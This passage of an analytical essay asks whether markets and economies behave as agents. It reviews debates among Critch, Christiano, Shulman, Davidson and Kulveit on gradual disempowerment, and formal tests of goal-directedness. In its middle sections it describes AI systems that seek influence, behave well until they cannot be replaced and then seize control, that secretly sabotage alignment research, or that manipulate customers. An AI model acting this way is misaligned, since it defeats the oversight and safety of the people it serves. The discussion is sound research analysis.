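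Still, a group is sure to behave like one buyer only under very demanding conditions. As Chiappori and Ekeland explain, for total purchases to depend only on total income, moving a dollar from one member to another must not change what the group buys. A billionaire and a cleaner would have to spend an extra dollar in the same way, and surveys of household spending show that people don't.

A representative consumer who buys exactly what everyone buys in total can still be a bad guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another but every person represented has the opposite preference. A representative may also stop matching the market when the rules change. For example, if regulators make investors put up more of their own money when they buy shares on credit, the rule affects only investors who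 borrow, so an imaginary investor who matched the market before the change may not match it afterwards. A claim about a market's objective is therefore least reliable when somebody intervenes, which is when we need it to predict whether the market will resist.

### What a market in equilibrium maximises

Economics also offers the best answer to this objection. Takashi Negishi's *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960) proves that a competitive market in equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everybody's utility, where utility is a number for how well off a person is in their own judgement. The less an extra dollar would add to a person's utility, the larger their weight.

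Suppose an island has 100 acres, and each acre produces one crate of either wine or beans. Ann owns 90 acres and spends 80 percent of her income on wine and 20 percent on beans. Bob owns the other 10 acres and spends 20 percent of his income on wine and 80 percent on beans. Ann buys 72 crates of wine and Bob buys 2, so the islanders plant 74 acres of grapes and 26 of beans. If both have standard (logarithmic) utility functions, a planner who maximised their combined utility, counting Ann's nine times as heavily as Bob's, would choose the same planting.

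If a court then decides that the land should have been shared equally, the islanders switch to 50 acres of each. Ann and Bob's preferences and the rules of the market are the same as before, but the objective has changed because the weights have. With utility functions of this kind, as Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes, a person's weight is proportional to their lifetime wealth. Anything that changes what people own, or what it is worth, therefore changes what the market maximises. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) constructs a potential for a whole economy, which reaches its maximum of zero only at the equilibrium, but this also depends on somebody first choosing the weights.

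A group can also behave unlike any of its members. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) consider people who each have a fixed attitude to risk. On the usual scale, 0 means caring only about the average result, and higher numbers mean more caution. Suppose two people who score 0.2 and 0.8 share a prize, and their preferences count equally. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, the pair scores 0.5 when the prize is about $1 but only 0.24 when it is about $100, although neither person has become bolder. For goods that people consume separately, they prove that such differences disappear only under conditions that economists' usual utility functions don't meet.

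Negishi's result has three limits that matter more here. It describes a resting point but doesn't show that the market will get there. The village of fishers and farmers also maximises a weighted sum when fish and bread cost the same, but the smallest disturbance sends prices away from that point. The proof also assumes that each person's utility depends only on what that person consumes, which leaves out pollution and every other externality. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the thousand fish farms on Scott Alexander's lake, where the market comes to rest at the worst result for everyone. Finally, the proof assumes that doubling a firm's inputs never more than doubles its output, which describes software poorly.

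When the theorem applies, it isn't very comforting, because someone with nothing to sell has a weight of zero. If machines did all the work, a perfectly competitive market would give no weight to anyone who owned no machines or other property.

### What makes a group an agent

A group can do better than a sum of purchases if it has a way to settle on a decision. If the three councillors adopted a rule never to reopen a rejected option, the builder could no longer lead them in a circle. They would have a settled plan that other people could rely on.

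In a 2011 book, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for a group to be an agent. It must have beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both together. These conditions, which also appear in List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, do not require a brain or feelings.

List tests whether a group is an agent by asking whether we can explain what it does without treating it as one. If our best explanations have to refer to the group's beliefs and goals, we have a provisional reason to think those beliefs and goals are real, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment fail this test. So do villagers who build a well together, because their separate intentions explain how the well gets built.

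An airline passes the test for agency fairly easily. Its budget includes a fuel price forecast, its board has set a profit target, and it orders planes that fit both. If the chief executive resigns, these normally stay in force until somebody with the authority changes them. Pettit (2023) adds that a group agent needs an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment. The airline has both, since it can sign a ten-year lease and a court can hold it to the terms.

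A state is a less clear-cut case than the airline. It has intelligence reports, declared aims and an army, and political scientists often model the Cold War as a game between two players. But the US Work Projects Administration of the 1930s had to stimulate the economy and also give immediate help to people without jobs, which called for different projects. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) uses this example to argue that bureaucracies have no single goal to optimise. List accepts that members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction, but he still counts the group as an agent as long as we need its agency to explain what it does overall. That seems right, since most people also have conflicting aims.

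Some philosophers doubt that even a firm is an agent. If board members say whatever will get them the decision they want, an observer has to study the members to predict the firm, and the firm's supposed beliefs explain little. This is a good reason to check who controls a firm before treating it as an agent. But an airline planning its prices rarely knows what each director of a rival airline thinks, and it can still predict much of what the rival will do from the rival's costs, fleet and profit target.

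When traders in the jet fuel market hear that a war may close a shipping route, the price of fuel for delivery next spring rises within minutes, so the price carries information about the future. This is the best argument that a market represents its situation. It is much harder to say what its goal would be. The market can balance supply and demand at a high price or a low one, and with ten airlines or two, and no mechanism in it corrects one of these results in favour of another. It also has no way to act on a goal, because every order comes from a trader with their own reasons. Once we know those reasons, treating the market as an extra agent explains nothing more.

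A video platform is harder to classify. The company that runs it is an agent for the same reasons as the airline. Its recommendation software predicts what each viewer will watch and chooses videos accordingly, so it may count as a simple agent too. But the ecosystem also includes creators who try to outguess the software, advertisers who want cheap space and viewers who want something to watch. Neither the company's plan nor any creator's plan directs the whole ecosystem. If the company came to control nearly everything the others did, the ecosystem would be little more than a large firm.

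### Markets and bureaucracies as ways of processing information

Markets seem to contain a surprising amount of knowledge, which the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain without assuming that markets have minds. They see markets and bureaucracies as "social technologies", arrangements that let millions of strangers work together by reducing complicated facts to something simple.

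Farrell (2023) writes in *Shoggoths amongst us* that systems such as markets and bureaucracies can't make choices on their own behalf, although each shows tendencies that we can't easily trace to any particular person's desires. He compares them to a Ouija board, on which several people's small pushes seem to spell out messages from a spirit. Both systems work by simplifying information. In Farrell's example of a market, a company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, only its price, which sums up the state of the mines, the shipping and the rival buyers. Bureaucracies use categories in a similar way, so a tax office can deal with millions of households because its forms leave out almost everything about them.

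Any such summary discards information, and the loss can hurt people. Farrell and Shalizi recount how nineteenth-century grain traders in Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers needn't inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking system was taking their money. The elevator owners were deliberately exploiting a grading system that had no purpose of its own.

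CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the same facts but classes markets, bureaucracies and machines together as artificial intelligences, because all three reduce the world to narrow inputs and look for patterns in them. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. If intelligence means processing information well, a market is very intelligent, but it can be so without having preferences.

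The disagreement with List is more substantial. Shalizi's *On Shoggothim* (2023) groups the corporation and the state with the market as information-processing systems that "actually run on human beings". Farrell and Shalizi say that the older systems of modern life lack anything we could reasonably call intentionality. This is convincing for markets but goes too far for firms and governments, at least on List's undemanding definition, because firms and governments write down forecasts and targets and change course when the forecasts stop matching the targets.

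Farrell and Shalizi treat large language models as another social technology, and think it is a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. This is harder to accept than the claim about markets, because an AI system that divides a day's programming into steps, and tries another route when one fails, meets List's conditions for agency much more clearly than the market for jet fuel does.

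### What the objection leaves standing

If a market isn't an agent, it can't foresee a threat and prepare for it, hide its intentions, bargain with a regulator or sacrifice profit this year to be safer in ten. Oil companies can do all of these things. Their lobbying protects the companies, not the economy, and sometimes harms other businesses, though it may look like the economy defending itself. Hagens's talk of survival instincts fails because nothing has organised the economy as a whole to look after itself, which is roughly the objection biologists made to a purposeful Gaia.

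A system can push steadily in a harmful direction without a single objective, as long as its members' interests agree on one point. Suppose the three councillors have a fourth option, which is to hand the money back, and all of them rank it last. They still can't agree on what to build, but in any vote between building something and handing the money back, they will vote to build. An outsider could reliably predict that the money will be spent, but not on what. Firms are often in the same position. They may want different things from governments, workers and each other, but every one of them gains by cutting its costs, so the pressure to cut costs is steady.

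The village market is an even clearer case. The villagers' total demand is too inconsistent to be that of any single buyer, and no villager wishes the fishers harm. But once bread becomes slightly more expensive than fish, each rise in the price of bread leads to another until the fishers have nothing to live on. The fish farms don't form a group agent either, yet a potential function predicts where they will end up.

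Shalizi allows for this objection in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He writes that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand and draw more of the world into their sphere, and he chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. He gives no evidence that the drive exists, and the long survival of families, charities and public parks suggests that it has limits. But his position is coherent, since a system can keep growing if growth rewards the people in it.

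An institution's blind spots can also cause harm on a large scale. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, and the central authorities took crops based on those figures. Farrell and Shalizi cite an estimate that more than 30 million people starved. The famine involved agents at every level, including leaders who set the policy and local officials who feared for their careers. None of them had to want a famine, and the false figures caused harm even though the bureaucracy had no mind of its own.

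## The objection that the danger lies in the agents inside the system

In Andrew Critch's story of the Production Web, automated companies compete until they have used up the farmland and oxygen that people need. For that to happen, a machine in charge of a company has to keep the factories running while its shareholders suffocate. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thinks the danger lies in that machine, because it would stop the factories if it were doing what the shareholders wanted.

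Critch published the story in March 2021, and he and Christiano argued about it at length in the comments. Both expected companies to automate nearly everything and reinvest most of what they earned. But Christiano pointed out that a company devoted to its shareholders would do the same, because that would earn them the most. Its machines would trade with other machines, and the shareholders could still spend the proceeds on whatever they liked, including clean air.

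He asked Critch to describe a decision in which an aligned machine chief executive, one trying to help its shareholders, harmed them. He saw no reason why such a machine wouldn't warn the board if it saw a disaster coming. He also asked how an economy could come to pursue production for its own sake if no person or machine in it cared about that. People already produce things to gain money and influence, and in his view most of what they make still turns into something people want.

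Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, thought the management software in the story was failing its own users, which is the ordinary alignment problem. But she allowed that AI systems working for different people could ruin something those people share, even if each system served its own user well.

Scott Alexander's lake is an example. Suppose each of the thousand fish farmers hands the farm over to a machine that does exactly what its owner wants. Each owner still gains by unplugging their filter, so all the machines would unplug the filters. Another commenter pointed out that companies can harm their own shareholders in a similar way, for example when a factory raises the share price by poisoning a town where some shareholders live.

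So Christiano's challenge has an answer on a small scale. It is harder to answer when the harm would kill everyone, because owners who know about it have a much stronger reason to make a deal. For the catastrophe to happen anyway, the machines would have to miss the danger, keep quiet about it, or warn boards that ignored them.

### Fewer meetings with the board

In Critch's answer, the automated chief executive at first meets the directors regularly, and they correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to hold fewer. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but none can risk stopping first, and antitrust law may keep them from agreeing to stop together.

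Christiano replied that such a machine isn't aligned, because it keeps the directors content while drifting away from what they want, and will let them die unless they keep checking. Alignment research is meant to prevent this. A trustworthy human manager doesn't start working against the owners just because they meet less often.

Critch thinks alignment is a matter of degree. A machine that gets 9,999 decisions in 10,000 right has far less than a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of getting a million right in a row. That is alarming only if a single mistake is fatal, and companies survive mistakes every day. The danger depends on whether mistakes pile up faster than somebody corrects them, and directors who hold fewer meetings will correct fewer of them.

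Critch also expects companies to use a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over their rivals, which is a lower standard than being safe for an economy in which everyone uses one. He thinks the root problem is a failure of bargaining, because the companies' boards can't agree on a higher standard.

One commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team can check the machine in a couple of days, the machine is nearly aligned and the board is being careless. If each check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the machine, it was badly misaligned from the start. Critch's story depends on checks that a board could easily make if its rivals made them too, but can't make alone without falling too far behind. Many safety measures are like that, which is one reason governments make them compulsory.

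### What it costs to look after people

Christiano's other main argument is that competition is too weak to push people out. Suppose the average owner in a fast-growing economy reinvests 99 percent of their income, and one owner reinvests 95 percent and lives on the rest. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is only about 31 percent.

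The same calculation is much less reassuring for people who spend more:

| Income reinvested | Growth in the owner's wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano put the world's current saving rate at about 25 percent. A family that saved at that rate would become ten times richer yet have almost no say in how the economy developed. But people whose wealth has grown a hundredfold can live well on a small part of their income, so they could easily save more. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from savers to spenders, and that wars take even more. None of this helps people who start with nothing.

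Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, had made a more extreme version of the argument in an earlier blog post. He imagined two civilisations spreading between galaxies, one that wants only to expand and one that wants to fill the universe with happy people. The second can send out the same probes as the first, with an extra instruction to start building happy societies once there is nowhere left to go. The instruction is so small that it might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, which would leave it a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach, so the gap can't grow large enough to be a serious handicap.

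The civilisation that cares about happiness keeps up by putting off everything it cares about. The economist Robin Hanson commented that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. People on Earth can't put off eating or breathing until the competition is over. Still, keeping them alive may not cost much. In a later debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 percent of world GDP, a fraction that would shrink as machines expanded the economy.

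Critch accepted that the cost is tiny in the long run. He worried about the early years, when people who care only about growth might get ahead before anyone organised against them. He thought they would cooperate easily because they all want the same simple thing, and that others would copy them to keep up. Christiano asked for an example, and argued that American widget makers who gave their methods to Chinese widget makers would lose money to American firms that sold theirs. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. But companies that care about their shareholders could make the same deal, so it gives no advantage to those that care only about production.

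Caution is a much bigger disadvantage if nobody has solved alignment yet. A participant in the later debate imagined two AI companies in a winner-take-all race. Either might be ahead by up to three months, with every lead equally likely. One of them stops for a month to work on keeping its AI under human control, and the work has a 50 percent chance of success. The company now wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which is a one-in-three chance, so its chance of winning with people still in charge is one in six. If it had known from the start how to keep control, it would have lost almost no time and had a chance of nearly one in two. This supports Christiano's view that most of the pressure would disappear if alignment slowed developers less, but it also shows how much damage competition can do until then.

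### Letting the machines negotiate

Kosoy suggested that if bargaining is the root failure, people could leave the bargaining to AI. Once each AI system is aligned to its own user, the users can ask their systems to work out how to cooperate. Even systems that were bad at cooperating would have a reason to redesign themselves if they thought the others might do the same. She thought the question needed more research, but that solving alignment for one user at a time might be enough.

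In the lake example, the farmers' machines could draw up José Luis Ricón's contract. But a machine loyal to Mike would hold out for payment on his behalf. Better negotiators find more deals, but they are also better at demanding a large share of the gains. One of Jan Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* later made the similar point that there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

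Another difficulty is that developers mostly train AI systems as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but once many such systems are in use, they change the world they learned from. Google DeepMind's *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) contends that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to cooperate, however good it is at solving problems. That is a reason to doubt that general intelligence will automatically bring skill at bargaining. It doesn't refute Kosoy, because her users could ask their systems to fix this problem too, if they do so early enough.

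Shulman thought few enough parties would be involved to make a deal possible. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing their own extinction, and they have avoided a nuclear war. If their AI advisers told them honestly that everyone was about to die, he expected them to force a slowdown. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove well over half of the risk.

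Critch was less confident. He saw a 10 percent or greater chance that two or more cultures would cause an involuntary extinction this century by gradually giving up control of their technology. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3 percent chance. Another commenter pointed out that an adviser can be honest and still be wrong. Generals who have seen an AI system do well at everything else might trust it to manage a nuclear standoff that it doesn't understand. Shulman answered that a system powerful enough to be given that job should be able to forecast the danger.

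He also conceded that the position could change if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, argues that each new owner of a powerful and obedient AI is one more player in a prisoner's dilemma, where whoever strikes first probably wins. People have survived the nuclear standoff so far, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Shulman's argument therefore depends both on alignment and on powerful AI remaining hard to copy or steal.

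### A slow failure with a different cause

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how people could lose control slowly, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

It starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes, but it can't easily count the crimes it has prevented. A machine that learns by trial and error to reduce reports may learn to discourage people from making them. Christiano expects similar trouble wherever people use AI to pursue a measurable stand-in for what they want. Companies would raise their profits by manipulating customers, and investors would get richer on paper while their advisers fooled them into thinking that their money was changing the world.

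For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system becomes more complicated, they have to leave that job to machines too, and those machines also learn by trial and error to satisfy something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

In Critch's story, competition leads boards to loosen their control over machines that were serving them fairly well. In Christiano's, it makes people use machines that never aimed at what people really wanted. Christiano presented his story as what would happen if researchers failed to solve alignment, but said in the comments that he thought they would probably solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

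In the second half of the essay, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well while people can replace them. Then a war or a cyberattack gives them an opportunity, and failures spread from one automated system to the next. Christiano thought this could happen whether the reasoning took place inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. That brings his view closer to Critch's, although the danger still comes from something that seeks influence.

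Commenting on *What failure looks like*, Shulman doubted that the slow stage would last. He thought people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and would undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

### Whether slow problems can wait

Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, applied similar reasoning to gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. If machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the machines' earnings go to their owners. The owners can have AI invest the money, and governments can tax any income that AI systems keep. He guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely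 as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson also thinks much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual loss of influence would happen over years, in plain sight. People would understand it better once it had begun, they would have AI to help them, and if everyone was losing influence, everyone would have a reason to resist. A machine planning a takeover would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, so people have to prepare for that in advance.

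In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano had already described how waiting could go wrong. Suppose people have handed the world's work to a collective system equivalent to 100 billion employees. The system could stop anyone who tried to take the work back, and if the machines count as "people", nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the attempt. Waiting is safe only if a clear warning comes while people can still manage without the machines.

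Davidson also relies on help from the same machines that would be causing the trouble. He expects this difficulty to resolve itself. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would spend years on alignment while the problem developed. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would be better than the last. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But he acknowledges an intermediate case in which the machines aren't plotting anything and just do whatever earns a good score. That could go on for a long time, and it is close to what Christiano described in 2019.

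Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In his scenario there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. To compete, people have to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and spend more than 99 percent of the resources on projects of no value to anyone else. People adopt beliefs that excuse this and choose AI that doesn't contradict them. Governments can't agree to stop because neither side's AI can tell whether the other's will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, which neither government will allow. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though it still relies on misaligned AI. When he tried to drop that assumption, he had to suppose that companies stopped selling truthful AI because customers disliked what it told them.

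### Whom the machines would serve

Kulveit replied that his argument doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts in a way that isn't terrible. His concern is whose wishes the system follows. He expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry, and a company's AI to serve the company, rather than the people nominally in charge. He thinks leaders are already often more like servants of their organisations than masters of them.

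He saw two possibilities for the US government. If its AI systems serve the government as a whole, officials will approve decisions they no longer make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country will have moved towards dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

In a related debate, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author imagined asking an AI of this kind for advice. The AI politely confirms that people are losing power and that the government needs massive reform. It then says it can't help, because advising anyone on how to destabilise the government would be illegal, and offers some mental health tips. Davidson and Shulman both rely on truthful AI to warn people in time, but the example shows that a truthful warning may be of little use if the only capable advisers work for the institution that needs changing.

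Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions, and why a system devoted to the state would neglect the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's best-known comparison is with the British monarchy. The government still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it spends them. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what might happen to them. The monarchy is therefore poor evidence that rulers won't notice they are losing power, though it is good evidence that a title can outlast the power behind it.

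Kulveit also doubted that owning shares would protect people, since the state has to enforce property rights and collect taxes. Davidson answered that everyone already depends on the state for this. One of Kulveit's defenders replied that people who lose their savings today can live on their wages, while people in a fully automated economy would have nothing else to live on. A co-author added that most people have survived even terrible governments because those governments needed them. If so, the two explanations reinforce each other, since a badly aligned machine or institution is more dangerous when it has no use for people.

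Christian List counts firms and governments as group agents, which narrows the disagreement further. If Kulveit is right about whom AI will serve, the danger does lie in agents inside the system, but those agents are institutions, and aligning each AI to the institution that owns it would make the institutions stronger.

### What each side would have to show

Critch and Kulveit need an example in which the machines tell their users the truth and follow their wishes, and the users understand the danger but still can't stop without losing too much. They also need to show that leaving people out gives an advantage large enough to matter before anyone can make a deal. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks aligned AI will perform much worse than AI built with less care, so companies won't use it even if they know how to make it. That would supply the missing advantage, but the machines in use would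 then be misaligned, as Christiano said.

Christiano and Shulman have to show that people will solve alignment before they depend too heavily on the machines, and that alignment will continue to require few resources as the machines improve. They also have to show that the most powerful systems will have few enough owners for those owners to reach an agreement. Davidson has to show that people with the power to change course will ask for honest advice and act on it. Even then, his argument shows only that those who own or control the machines would be protected.

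Some of this can be measured. If companies that checked their AI less often regularly took customers from companies that checked it more, even after good alignment methods had become cheap, Critch would have much of the evidence he needs. Christiano's view would look considerably stronger if the careful companies kept their customers.

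## How to test whether a system pursues a goal

Researchers can partly test whether an economy has goals of its own or only the people, firms and machines inside it do. Since 2018, they have proposed several ways to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that merely tends to end up in a particular state. They designed these tests mainly for software, but the reasoning also applies to a gasoline market under a price cap.

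### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

One way to test whether a system pursues a goal is to compare how well its behaviour is predicted by a goal and by a description of its mechanism. Newton's laws directly predict the curve of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. For a program that plays Go, a full mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this comparison from Daniel Dennett and turns it into a calculation.

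They describe a system either as a device, which follows rules such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right", or as an agent, which chooses actions that bring it closer to a goal. Each description starts with a probability of one half. The observer works out how likely the system's behaviour would be under each, averaging over many possible rules and goals, and applies Bayes' rule:

odds of agent to device = P(behaviour if agent) ÷ P(behaviour if device)

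"Agents and Devices" applies this test to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. The test still classed it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. When it ran in circles, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. A triangle that moved along the walls looked as if it wanted to avoid them, but a rule about turning explained its path far better.

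That last result depends partly on the list of goals. The list included only goals of reaching one of the balloons, so "avoid the walls" was never compared with the rule about turning.

Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "heat when the room is below 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The price-capped gasoline market looks borderline too, because we can explain the line equally briefly by saying the market has a goal or by describing the drivers' own motives. We can't choose between these explanations just by watching the line grow.

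### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, provided it had a chance to find out. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same if someone widened the pipe. A person who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger rock.

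Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 30 percent. Suppose the ice then gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 percent of the time. Heading left now gives it the 70 percent chance. A mouse that has had time to learn this will start heading left, which is evidence that it was moving to get the cheese.

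Two further checks make the test stricter. In the first, the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square regardless of what it chooses. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the ice, because its choices no longer affect where it ends up. If it keeps adjusting, the adjustment has some other cause. In the second, the mouse moves freely but the experimenter hands out the cheese at random. A mouse that wants only the cheese will then ignore the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting.

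A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the engineers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, where a trained program that has stopped learning usually fails but the process that trained it passes.

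The test can also reveal aims that designers overlooked. Recommendation software may push people towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier paper suggested rewarding the software for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. But developers usually build such models from people's past clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the software would then still be steering opinions, because if recommendations began to affect people's opinions differently, the predicted clicks would change and so would the recommendations.

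### Scoring a goal's predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour compared with chance. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of one half. Someone who knew that it wanted cheese, but not very reliably, could give 0.8 to the direction of the cheese. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability:

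0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. The score is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect.

Goals that are easy to achieve score lower, even when the system achieves them perfectly. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a simulated grid from one square to as many as four, the score for the best route fell because more routes would have succeeded. The more specific goal of reaching the nearest target squares still scored highly. For the same reason, an economy's survival is weak evidence that it aims to survive, since it could have survived by behaving in an enormous number of ways.

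Historical records alone are not enough to calculate the score, because calculating it requires trying out other behaviour in the same surroundings. This is easy in a simulated grid and close to impossible in a national economy. A low score can also be misleading if the researchers didn't test for the goal the system was actually pursuing.

A system may also fail because it lacks skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a language model does a task with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model does no better than random. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best. The same distinction applies to institutions, since a lobby that loses every vote may be trying as hard as one that wins.

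### How much depends on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no test of agency can be neutral. The observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without a rule for which goals are meaningful, even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees would count as having the goal of doing so.

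Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that we can rarely say exactly what a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. A second mouse makes the problem much harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to find the best move grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They recommend simulating many agents together to see how goal-directed behaviour arises.

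For markets, the most important choice is where to draw the boundary. The oil market resists regulation if we count the oil companies' lobbyists as part of it, but not if we count only buying and selling. The lobbyists will go to the legislature under either definition. People who disagree about whether to call something an agent can therefore still agree on how it will respond when a regulator intervenes, which is what the regulator needs to know.

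### When a group behaves like one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies that standard to groups. It treats a group as a single agent if doing so predicts what the group will do after someone changes its members' incentives or preferences.

Researchers simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They compared this with a baseline prediction that pollution levels would stay the same.

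| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens state what each level is worth to them, and pay for the effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

So whether a group of citizens behaves like an agent depends on how they make decisions. The 95 percent figure is partly due to the design of the simulation, because the first voting rule in effect adds up the citizens' preferences, and the researchers assumed that a country's preferences take the same mathematical form as a citizen's. The result for median voting is more informative.

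Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a whole can't be an agent in any interesting sense if each of its parts follows a fixed rule and never adapts to anything else. Drivers do adapt to one another, so the proof doesn't rule out that the gasoline market is an agent.

Coordination is easier to detect than a shared goal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests whether data on three AI agents predict the group's result better than data on any two of them. The agents propose numbers that must add up to a hidden total, and they learn only whether their sum was too high or too low. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the agents complemented each other when the experimenter told them to think about what the others might do. But the experimenter had also set the target, so the group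 hadn't acquired a goal of its own.

### The price cap, step by step

Under the $1 price cap, drivers wait four hours to buy 20 gallons of gasoline, which is worth $3 a gallon to them. To apply the causal test, we need a possible agent, an action and a goal. The agent would be the market, and its action would be the length of the line.

A balance between the fuel people want and the fuel on sale is a better candidate for the goal than the more obvious one, a full price of $3. The line brings about that balance by putting some people off. The full price doesn't work as the goal because Kenton and colleagues require the variables to be logically independent, and the full price is $1 plus the cost of the wait, so a longer line raises it by definition.

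Suppose we change the effect of waiting. If drivers can work in their cars, an hour in line costs them $5 instead of $10. A four-hour wait no longer deters enough people, so the line grows to eight hours. If the government instead gives out ration coupons that guarantee fuel to whoever holds them, the lines disappear and people sell each other coupons for $2 a gallon. In both cases the market seems to reach the same balance in a different way, so it appears to pass the test.

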